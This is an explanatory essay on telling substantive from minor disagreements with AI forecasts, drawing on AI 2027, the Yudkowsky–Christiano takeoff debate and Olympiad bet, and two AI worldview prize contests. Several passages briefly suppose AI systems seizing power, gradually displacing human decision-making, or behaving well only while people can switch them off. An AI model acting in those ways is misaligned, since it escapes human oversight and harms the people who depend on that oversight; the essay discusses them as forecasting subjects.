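# What counts as a substantive rather than a minor disagreement with an AI forecast or scenario

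## What a scenario claims, and how to test whether a disagreement matters

People publish their expectations about artificial intelligence mainly as forecasts and scenarios. A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability or a date attached, such as "there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do all the coding at some AI company by 2030". A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could go, and its authors need not think it more likely than not. Objections to either vary greatly in importance. Someone who thinks powerful AI is forty years away rejects nearly everything in a scenario set in 2027, while someone who only objects to the month given for a cyberattack may accept all the rest. Most disputes fall somewhere between these, and the two sides often disagree about whether the difference between them is substantive.

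### The parts of a scenario

A timeline is the date, or range of dates, when someone expects AI to reach a specified capability. Often that capability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work people do, though writers set very different thresholds for it.

A timeline forecast usually spreads probability over many years, so more than one date can summarise it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with the other 43 per cent spread thinly over later years and "never". She can truthfully give 2027, which is her mode (the most likely year), or 2030, which contains her median (the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived). The median falls in 2030 because her cumulative probability is 47 per cent at the end of 2029 and 57 per cent a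 year later.

This caused confusion over AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and the team kept 2027 partly because it was still his mode. Some newspapers later compared that old mode with his new median as if the two were the same kind of number. The team corrected this mistake in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

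A mechanism is the causal process a scenario relies on. In many AI scenarios, the mechanism is AI speeding up AI research, so that each generation of systems helps build the next one sooner. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. A failure mode is a way things go wrong, such as a sudden takeover by AI systems or a gradual loss of human influence. A core assumption is one whose removal changes a forecast's main conclusion.

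Forecasters also rely on a measurement called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known figures, and some forecasters extrapolate the trend to guess when AI will be able to do a whole research job.

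### Why a detailed story is nearly always wrong somewhere

Suppose a scenario contains ten claims, each independent of the others, and its authors are right to give every one of them 80 per cent. The chance that all ten come true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 per cent. On average, two of the ten fail. Authors who can manage 90 per cent a claim get the whole list right 35 per cent of the time, but if they then write twenty claims instead of ten they are back at 12 per cent. So a reader who disagrees with something in a scenario is in good company, and the authors are usually part of it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview with another of the scenario's authors, Lifland recalled that the team gave perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals it had assigned to its fictional AI. It had to write something down, and any specific answer would have been unlikely.

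The ten-claim story can still be the best single guess, even though it is less likely than all the alternatives combined. If each claim independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A rival story that keeps nine of the claims and reverses the tenth has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or a little under 3 per cent, so the original is four times as likely.

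A scenario that picks the most likely event at every step, however, will contain too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of a world with a 3 per cent chance each month of something very strange happening. A writer who always chooses the more likely outcome for each month will never include a strange event, yet the chance of at least one is 52 per cent over two years (1 − 0.97²⁴) and 67 per cent over three. Lifland suspects that his team should have included more shocks, though he knows that any particular shock almost certainly won't happen and that critics will say so.

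The arithmetic above assumes that a scenario's claims are independent, but in real scenarios they aren't. Lifland expects early automation of coding and a fast takeoff to go together, since both would follow if AI needed less computing power and fewer new algorithms than people fear. A forecaster who gives each a 30 per cent chance and treats them as unrelated gives the pair 9 per cent. If she thinks early automation would raise the chance of a fast takeoff to 60 per cent, the pair gets 18 per cent. In the extreme case, where ten claims are either all true or all false, the chance that all ten are true is the same as the chance of any one, 80 per cent. Claims are usually linked by the mechanism behind them, so refuting the mechanism may undermine half a dozen details at once, while refuting one detail often leaves the others unaffected.

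### Agreeing on a number for opposite reasons

Two people can also give the same forecast and disagree about nearly everything behind it. Suppose Ada thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2035 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it comes, while Ben puts those chances at 10 per cent and 80 per cent. Both then give an 8 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and leads to catastrophe, and anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that they agree.

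New information could make Ada's and Ben's forecasts diverge immediately. If both were persuaded that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, Ada's figure would fall from 8 per cent to 5 and Ben's would rise from 8 to 40. If engineers instead found a safety technique that took 5 percentage points off the risk from AGI once it exists, Ada's total would halve to 4 per cent, while Ben's would fall only to 7.5. The arguments that matter most to Ada are about what AGI would do, while Ben could be reassured, for now, by an argument that it isn't coming. A forecast's headline number is therefore a poor guide to which objections its author ought to care about.

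### Six tests

Forecasters, critics and funders have used several tests to decide whether an objection is serious. They usually don't say which test they are using.

| Test | Question | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Would the authors have written a different story? | A small error in a company's chip count leaves the plot alone. If AI cannot speed up AI research, the plot is gone. |
| Headline | How far does the main result move? | Correcting one input shifts a model's median for AGI from 2030 to 2031, or to 2045. |
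| Crux | Would the answer change either side's view of the larger question? | "I would give up my 2030 date if AI still could not finish week-long projects in 2028." |
| Decision | Would anyone act differently? | A ministry hires the same AI inspectors whether it expects AGI in 2031 or 2034, but not if it expects it in 2070. |
| Observation | Do the two sides expect to see different things? | One side expects economic growth to double within two years of AGI, and the other expects a slow climb. |
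| Word | Is the dispute only about a word? | Two people agree on what a new model can do and quarrel over whether to call it AGI. |

The story test makes the authors the judges of whether a disagreement matters. AI Futures Project's *About Us* offers a reward to anyone whose argument would have led the AI 2027 team to write the scenario "substantially differently". By Lifland's account, the team could adjust its figures for computing power late in the drafting without changing much else, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant a great deal of rewriting. However, the effort of rewriting isn't a reliable measure of how much a disagreement matters. The team left its dates in place after Kokotajlo's median had moved, in part, as Astral Codex Ten admits, because changing them would have been annoying. The fair test is what the authors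 would write if they were starting again from scratch.

Authors who judge their own scenario can also protect it by calling every failure a matter of detail. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, described how scientists do something similar, often with good reason. On his account, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters decide not to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. He imagined a Newtonian faced with a planet that strays from its predicted path. The Newtonian proposes an unseen second planet; when telescopes fail to find it, he proposes a cloud of dust that hides it; when a satellite finds no cloud, he blames the satellite's instruments, never the law of gravitation. Logic permits this because a failed prediction refutes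 only the core and the belt taken together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains. Lakatos judged a programme by whether its repairs led to new predictions, some of which came true. By that standard, a forecaster who responds to each missed date only by moving the date has not justified keeping the core of the forecast.

The headline test leaves less to the authors' judgment. When a forecast comes from an explicit model, anyone with a copy can change an input and see the new output. Somebody still has to choose which output counts as the headline. In the example of Ada and Ben, the result of the test depends on whether the headline is the chance of catastrophe or the chance of AGI.

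### Finding the crux

The crux test comes from a method for productive argument that Duncan Sabien set out in *Double crux* (2017) for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Suppose one person believes a statement A and another denies it. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about. B must be such that the believer would give up A if B turned out false, and the sceptic would accept A if B turned out true. In Sabien's example, A is that middle-school pupils should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms soften class distinctions between rich and poor pupils. For AI, A might be "superintelligence will follow within a year of AI that can do all AI research", and B "better algorithms alone, without more chips, can keep AI progress accelerating for that year". Finding B doesn't show whether A is true, but the two people now agree on what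 would settle the question.

According to CFAR, the parties start the search by defining their terms and finding specific test cases, preferring questions about what to do over questions about what is true. Each then lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. Finally, each imagines finding out that they were wrong about B and checks whether they would really change their mind. This last step matters because people tend to name a reason that sounds good, then find that they hold the same belief even when the reason fails.

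Sometimes the search turns up nothing, and the essay describes a case in which this is quite reasonable. A person may have eight supporting reasons, any five of which would be enough. The view survives three refutations but not a fourth, though the fourth may be no stronger than the others. Many people hold their views on AGI in roughly this way, with some weight on trends in computing power, some on benchmark scores, and some on what researchers at the companies say. A critic who takes the reasons one at a time will be told each time that the point is minor. Each reply is correct, but the refutations may still add up to enough to defeat the view.

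Sabien's definition is also all-or-nothing, but forecasters mostly express their beliefs as probabilities. For them, a crux is better understood as a question whose answer would substantially change their probability, and researchers have since found ways to measure how much.

### Decisions and observations

Under the decision test, whoever has to act judges whether a disagreement matters, and that person may care about quite different things from the forecaster. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with its apparent thesis about when AGI might come but rejected its apparent practical conclusion. The commenter argued that most people should still concentrate on the early dates, because work aimed at them has more leverage: fewer people are preparing for an early arrival, plans are easier to aim because the world will have changed less by then,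 and an early arrival is more dangerous. It is at least as common for people to disagree about timelines but agree about what to do. Two organisations, for example, might have identical budgets even though their median forecasts are five years apart.

In the observation test, events settle the disagreement, provided the parties say beforehand what they expect. It can be surprisingly hard to find where their expectations differ. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away, while Lifland's median at one point was about 2031. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies a crucial difference in how much they think scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, indicate about progress towards human-level AI, rather than in how fast they expect those scores to improve. A year of excellent scores would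 therefore do little to settle their disagreement. To test each other's views, they would need some other measure, perhaps how much paid work AI takes over.

### Barring the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. He proposes a test called the method of elimination. The parties stop using the suspect term and look for a sentence they still disagree on, where settling it either way would bring them to agree on the original question too. If they find one, they should argue about that instead. If they can't, the dispute was almost certainly about the word.

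His two contrasting examples are Pluto and O.J. Simpson. If people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet can't use the word "planet", they may have nothing left to disagree about. But people arguing over whether Simpson is a murderer would still disagree about whether he stabbed his ex-wife, even if they couldn't use the word "murderer".

The term "AGI" suits a variant that Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, which gives each side's definition its own label. Suppose Carol says AGI will arrive in 2028 and Dan says 2045. Let AGI₁ be Carol's meaning, an AI that can do any desk job as well as a typical employee, and AGI₂ be Dan's, an AI that outdoes the best human at every task, including physical work. If both would answer 2028 for AGI₁ and 2045 for AGI₂, they disagreed only about what "AGI" means. If Dan would instead answer 2038 for AGI₁, their dispute was partly verbal, and ten of the seventeen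 years between them reflect a real disagreement. Careful forecasters try to avoid such confusion by describing the milestone in terms of behaviour. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI 2027 team forecasts an "Automated Coder", which exists once the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Technical terms can cause the same trouble. In its model, Lifland's team counts an AI as succeeding at a task only if it is at least as efficient as a human would be, while METR, as he understands it, sets no such resource limit. Two people may therefore quote different time horizons for the same model while agreeing about everything it can do. Definitions of "takeoff" also differ, since Lifland measures it from when AI fully automates coding and others measure it from a later point.

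This test is easy to overuse. Chalmers points out that words matter when something depends on them, as in laws and contracts. If a contract gives one party new rights once AGI exists, billions may depend on what "AGI" means. Calling a dispute merely verbal is also somewhat rude, since it tells people they have been wasting their time. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that the charge carries a heavy burden of proof in philosophy, where people choose their words with care. Arguments about AGI are mostly less careful, but critics should still run the test before calling a dispute verbal.

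### Where the tests give different verdicts

Suppose two scenarios both end with humanity losing control by 2040, and their authors both give that outcome a 20 per cent probability. In one, an AI system seizes power within weeks. In the other, governments and firms hand over one decision after another to AI until people have no say left. The scenarios agree under the headline test but differ almost entirely under the story test. In this case they also differ under the decision test, because a government worried about a seizure of power would examine AI systems before their release, while one worried about a slow handover would limit which decisions officials may delegate.

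The conflict can also arise within one team's work over time. In the August 2026 update, the AI 2027 team reported that its model and evidence had noticeably improved and that its dates had become only slightly earlier. Very little had changed on the headline test, but a critic of the old evidence would need to start again. It also matters, as with Ada and Ben, whether the dates barely moved because nothing important changed or because several large changes cancelled out.

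The observation test is least reliable in the cases where it would be most useful. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether an AI that behaves well while people can switch it off will still behave well once they can't. Both expect to see the same good behaviour until then, but only one wants to deploy the system. Because their disagreement affects that decision, expecting the same evidence for now doesn't make it minor.

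Two people can apply the same test to a disagreement and get different results. Chalmers observes that a sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another. Whether a disagreement is a crux or affects a decision also depends on the people involved. Lifland could treat the computing-power figures in AI 2027 as adjustable because the story came out much the same without them. An official who licenses exports of AI chips might read the scenario mainly for those figures, and for that official an error in them would be its most important flaw.

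## How Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet on sudden or gradual progress

In late 2021, two AI safety researchers tried to settle a disagreement by finding an event on which their predictions differed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought AI would transform the world abruptly and with little economic warning. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought the change would be fast but continuous. On 22 November, MIRI (2021) published the first of their conversations, in which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argue over Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" and then look for something to bet on.

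### Two models of the final years

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is fast by ordinary standards. In his essay, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy usually grows 3 or 4 per cent a year, which doubles it in about twenty years.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. Developers try to make their systems useful, so the slightly worse one will already earn a great deal of money and attract investment. By the time AI is close to the dangerous level, companies will have put trillions into research and found most of the easy improvements, so a small team can't leap far ahead. At some point AI makes the whole research community twice as productive. The next doubling might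 take six months, and the one after that three. If doubling times kept halving from twelve months, all the doublings would happen within two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months), so the continuous process Christiano describes still ends very quickly.

Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone more or less at once. He accepted that the underlying technology would improve in small steps, but denied that its impact would therefore grow in small steps too. His example was a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. He thought AI that improves itself would have a similar threshold.

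He also pointed to chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, as AI companies do, so usefulness could jump while what evolution did select for changed smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the jump still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can make it vastly more general. He thought regulation would hold back the economic boom, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval takes years.

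The two also disagreed about which parts of the dispute mattered. Christiano had defined the disagreement by the path of the economy, which Yudkowsky considered a detail. Yudkowsky was even willing to imagine AI doubling world output over four years before the end, but commented "so what", because everyone would still die. He complained that whenever he sketched one way a takeoff might go, readers treated the sketch as central to his worldview and thought the smallest deviation refuted it.

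### Looking for something to bet on

They first considered betting on Codex, OpenAI's then-new coding model. Christiano expected its value to climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. They considered letting Christiano win if income rose smoothly and Yudkowsky win if it jumped. But programmers might be slow to adopt even a suddenly better tool, which would unfairly smooth the income curve, and competition might keep income well below the tool's real value.

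Other proposed bets fell through for different reasons. Christiano predicted that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI, but Yudkowsky had no counter-prediction. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its annual growth would be closer to twofold than tenfold. Yudkowsky thought the number of users could jump sharply, but wasn't sure anyone could charge much for it. He cared far less than Christiano about such figures and had not tried to become an expert in them.

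World economic growth looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's story much better than his own. But Yudkowsky could only win the bet when the world was ending. Christiano tried again in the comments on a later post, offering odds based on a better than 25 per cent chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045, and ran into the same problem.

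Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought the other's view was compatible with too many outcomes. Yudkowsky said the early events in Christiano's story could happen in many ways that didn't lead to its ending. When Christiano spoke of AI making people twice as good at AI research, Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program that helped to design a chip would count. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field's output doubled, with all the real bottlenecks in place, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers made this impossible. Yudkowsky also suspected that after any jump, somebody would find a related graph that showed smooth progress. Readers argued over a case like this in the comments on the conversation. Matthew Barnett noted that the language model GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of trend on a standard text-prediction benchmark, and the writer Gwern replied that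 GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with that benchmark.

Christiano's complaint was that Yudkowsky seemed to say "who knows, could be anything" about each product, and yet described people like Christiano as caught flat-footed whenever something surprising happened. Someone who gives surprises more probability ought to lose a little credit each time nothing surprising occurs. Since one such event says very little, Christiano suggested a batch. Suppose he gives each of eight independent surprises a 4 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12 per cent. If none of them happens, the record favours Christiano by

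(0.96 / 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2.0.

If exactly one of the eight events happens, the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of (0.12 / 0.04) × (0.88 / 0.96)⁷ ≈ 1.6. Even eight bets would therefore have changed an observer's view only modestly, and Yudkowsky and Christiano made fewer than eight.

### The Olympiad wager

The bet they found came out of the comments on the first conversation. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Marcus explains in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, each worth seven points. Typically about 8 per cent win gold. Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised at all" if AI reached gold level in 2024. Christiano put the chance at about 1 per cent, and at less than 4 per cent by the end of 2025. When a reader mentioned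 that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8 per cent for 2025, Yudkowsky said his own figure was at least 16 per cent.

Christiano then looked at past contest papers and raised his probability after finding that in some years four complete solutions out of six are enough for gold. In February 2022, he recorded their final positions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16 per cent. Christiano separately gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number six. They bet what he called epistemic credit, not money.

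He spelled out the conditions more fully before the 2025 contest, in a statement that appears on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the page of a prediction market about the bet:

- Someone must have built the AI before the contest and must not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It has the same four and a half hours a day as the students.
- It may write proofs in ordinary or formal language, but must settle on a single proof for each problem.
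- Only complete solutions count.
- If a company marks its own system's answers, Christiano accepts the result as long as it looks defensible.

Yudkowsky's wording left one ambiguity, since he had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which might have let a system attempt the problems months later. Christiano said he would have raised his probability to 10 per cent for that version.

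Shortly before the result, the market stood at 45 per cent. On 19 July 2025 a researcher at OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold level, and Google DeepMind then announced that it had also reached gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI hadn't entered the contest and evaluated its own model. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Willison (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both systems scored 35 out of 42 by solving problems one to five and failing on six. Five full solutions make exactly 35 points, so the gold didn't depend on partial credit. July also met the deadline on either reading, so Yudkowsky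 had won. Christiano had been more confident in doubting that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and that year's contest didn't prove him wrong.

Neither man seems to have published a full account of how the result affected his views. A late comment under Christiano's post says that the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Christiano's most detailed reflections are in a statement he made before the contest, where he said that public progress in AI mathematics since the bet had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He attributed his first, much lower guesses to overestimating how hard tasks in his own field are, and to Yudkowsky having picked the thing he most disagreed with.

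### How far a factor of two moves an observer

Bayes' rule says how much such a result should matter to someone watching. The observer takes the odds they gave the two views beforehand and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one view gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. For an AI gold the ratio was

0.16 / 0.08 = 2,

in Yudkowsky's favour. Without a gold it would have been 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's. Measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds, Yudkowsky stood to gain 1 and Christiano about an eighth.

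| Observer's credence in Yudkowsky's view beforehand | After an AI gold | After no AI gold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

An undecided observer would need seven independent wins of this size to become 99 per cent sure that Yudkowsky was right. Becoming as sure of Christiano's view would take 51 wins for him.

The table overstates the evidence from the bet, because it assumes that each man's number followed from his theory of AI. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that the numbers reflect the theories, and that otherwise both theories imply 12 per cent. Then the probability of the gold is 14 per cent under Yudkowsky's theory and 10 per cent under Christiano's. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, and after a gold the undecided observer should put 58 per cent on Yudkowsky's theory instead of 67. One commenter on the bet suggested a much lower ratio,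 about 1.05, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed. He had first written that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but he moved this to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much.

He had nevertheless said that an AI winning gold would change his opinions considerably. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and his probability of a "hard" (very sudden) takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50. The second change more than doubles the odds, which is surprising because the same post lists reasons why the bet was weak evidence about sudden progress. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a jump there wouldn't contradict Christiano's claim that progress is smooth in crowded, profitable fields.

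The gold is better evidence about timelines than about takeoff. It came earlier than Christiano expected, but an AI had reached silver standard the year before, and going from silver to gold in a year is hardly the leap that Yudkowsky's theory requires. People who followed the debate often conflated the two questions, as another commenter observed, because Christiano expected both later dates and smoother progress.

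How the systems won may be more informative than the fact that they won. Christiano's main worry had been that a more traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with suitable problems, and he thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. The winners were general-purpose language models working without tools, which *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) treats as a big deal for AI reasoning in general. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the five problems they solved were all significantly easier than the hardest one solved by Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaProof. The bet could only resolve yes or no, so its outcome reflected none of these details.

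### Whether having no bet means having no disagreement

Two people can really disagree even if they can't find a bet. Yudkowsky said that his story looks like business as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, while in Christiano's, growth stays smooth through the end of the world. Both men know that extending a straight line is usually the best way to forecast the next few years, so they will tend to make the same short-term forecasts.

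This is a coherent position, like that of the two engineers who expect the same good behaviour from an AI until people can no longer switch it off. As long as both views give each observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observations don't favour either view.

The search for a bet also failed for reasons unrelated to how much Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed. They had trouble measuring a jump, they cared about different quantities, and Yudkowsky couldn't collect on a growth bet until it was too late. Christiano also wondered whether betting was a good use of time. We can reasonably infer "no disagreement" from "no bet" only when a bet would have been easy to write and both sides could have collected.

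Christiano mostly made a narrower argument. He was "fine with the crux being something" that produced no empirical disagreement beforehand, but if both views predicted the next five years equally well, Yudkowsky couldn't claim afterwards that events had borne him out. This seems right, and it is awkward for Yudkowsky, who had cited the Go program AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 as evidence that progress tends to come in sudden jumps. If those successes support his view, then it has implications for ordinary AI progress, and he should be able to give odds on the next few cases.

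In practice, Yudkowsky continued to treat new results as evidence. In a later exchange with Christiano, he called one finding an "iota of evidence" for Christiano and thought another, an Atari-playing system called EfficientZero, might falsify Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano never accepted that the two views agreed about the near term. He thought they probably differed over how boring and continuous the present world is, and offered to bet on almost any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose.

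## Prizes for changing a funder's forecast, with thresholds set in advance

Yudkowsky and Christiano left observers to judge how much the Olympiad result should matter. A funder can instead state in advance how much its forecast would have to change for it to act differently, and pay anyone who changes the forecast that much. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried this in September 2022, offering up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its probabilities (Nick Beckstead and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*).

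They strongly suspected at least one of the following: the concern with AI was a misguided sideshow, the fund should concentrate on AI even more, or it was right to worry but was working on the wrong parts of the problem. They wanted to find out quickly because the fund would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars based on the answer.

### The thresholds and what they mean as odds

The fund published a probability for each of three questions, along with the revised values that would earn a prize. The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he described them as the odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against.

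| Question | Starting probability | $500,000 thresholds | Change in odds | $1.5 million thresholds | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or a drastic loss of future potential because humans lose control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | ÷ 2.3 or × 3.1 | below 3% or above 75% | ÷ 5.7 or × 17 |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | ÷ 2.25 or × 3.3 | below 3% or above 75% | ÷ 8.1 or × 12 |
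| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30%, with no upper threshold | ÷ 3.5 | none | – |

The odds columns come from dividing each probability by its complement. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and a 45 per cent chance is odds of 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82, which is 3.3 times as high. An entrant who wanted $500,000 therefore needed an argument as strong as evidence with a likelihood ratio between 2.25 and 3.5. The Olympiad gold, with a ratio of 2, would have been too weak, because evidence of that strength moves 20 per cent up to 33 per cent or down to 11 per cent, and both are within the thresholds.

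In terms of probability, the thresholds are simpler, as each is roughly half or double the starting value. The third question may have had no upper threshold because 60 per cent can't double. An entrant who raised that forecast to 95 per cent would have won no threshold prize, despite multiplying the odds by almost 13, which takes very strong evidence. This is more reasonable for a funder than it may seem, because the expected harm from AI is proportional to its probability, and going from 60 to 95 per cent raises that harm by only about 60 per cent.

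The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and another $200,000 for a standard critique of its position, even if they did not change its forecasts. It guaranteed $50,000 each to the three analyses that most informed its overall view, and $15,000 each to at least three more.

### Why the fund paid only for large shifts

The main reason Beckstead and colleagues gave was that large changes in probability would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work. This is the decision test with a numerical threshold. Suppose a fund believes that, when the risk is 15 per cent, a dollar spent on AI safety does 1.5 times as much good as a dollar spent on preventing pandemics, and that this ratio is proportional to the risk. If an essay persuades the fund that the risk is 12 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the money should still go to AI safety. At 7 per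 cent, the ratio is 0.7 and the money should go to preventing pandemics.

A fund that spreads its money over many projects has a further reason to care mostly about large shifts, which a commenter on Beckstead's announcement worked out. Suppose a fund thinks short and long timelines equally likely and splits its budget evenly between projects suited to each. If it moves to 51 per cent for short timelines, it reallocates 1 per cent of the budget, and that money does only slightly more good than before. If it moves to 60 per cent, it reallocates ten times as much, and the average gain per dollar is also about ten times as large. When returns diminish logarithmically, the total gain from moving to a probability p is

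p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5),

which is 0.0002 at 51 per cent and 0.0201 at 60. The larger shift is ten times the size and worth a hundred times as much.

That argument supports prizes that grow steeply with the size of the shift, but not a sharp cut-off. An entrant who lowered the chance of AGI by 2043 from 20 to 10 per cent would win $500,000. Another who lowered it to 12 per cent, and also lowered the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 9 per cent, would cross neither threshold. But if we treat the chance of catastrophe as the risk from AGI that arrives by 2043, the first entrant cuts the combined risk from 3 to 1.5 per cent, and the second cuts it further, to about 1.1 per cent.

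Another commenter proposed paying for every change in the fund's forecast, however small, instead of setting thresholds. With thresholds, an entrant who has evidence on both sides has a reason to publish only the evidence for one, and two good essays that push the forecast in opposite directions may both win nothing. The fund had partly foreseen such problems, since its rules let it split a prize between entries that together moved its forecast past a threshold.

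### From the Future Fund to Open Philanthropy

The fund never applied its thresholds because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the December deadline, and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement, in a personal capacity, that the prizes would very probably never be paid. One entrant wrote in *Will AI Worldview Prize funding be replaced* that they had already spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned five more.

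Another large funder of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy, stepped in within weeks. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a new contest with less money, different judges and a different definition of a winning entry. When Open Philanthropy (2023) published the details, the two questions were nearly the same as before: the probability of AGI by 2043, and the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. The thresholds had gone. An essay could now inform a judge in any of three ways:

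- It could change the judge's central estimate.
- It could change the shape of the judge's probability distribution, which might affect strategy even if the central estimate stayed put.
- It could clarify a concept or identify a crux, and so show what research to do next, without changing anyone's probabilities.

Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), judges gave each essay up to ten points for changing their beliefs and up to ten for clarifying the underlying concepts, weighted at 67 and 33 per cent. An essay that earned 3 for changing beliefs and 10 for clarifying concepts would therefore score 5.3, ahead of the 5.0 for an essay that earned 7 and 1.

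The judges also disagreed widely with each other. Their probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to about 45 per cent, coincidentally the Future Fund's two thresholds for the same question. Their probabilities for catastrophe ranged from about 5 to about 50 per cent, a factor of 19 in odds. These disagreements were very substantive by the Future Fund's standard, yet Open Philanthropy could run an AI programme despite having them among its staff. Perhaps its grants depended less on the exact probabilities than the Future Fund had supposed. Or perhaps only some of the judges' probabilities mattered to those grants, since the panel included staff from its global health team.

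### What the judges learned

The contest drew 135 entries. In September 2023, Schukraft named six winners, who shared $225,000 (*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an essay on financial markets. They argued that people who expect AI to make everyone rich soon, or to kill everyone, have little reason to save, so real interest rates should be high if investors expect either. Rates weren't high, so either the markets were wrong or such AI was not close.

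The other first prize went to Quintin Pope, who disputed the kind of argument Yudkowsky had drawn from chimpanzees. Pope argued that humans leapt ahead because they became able to pass large amounts of knowledge between generations, and that nothing in how companies train AI would produce a similar leap. The remaining winners argued that AI is unlikely to become deceptive by default, estimated the risk of takeover from historical comparisons, defended the safety of AI that imitates people, and recalculated the risk to reflect uncertainty about each step of the argument.

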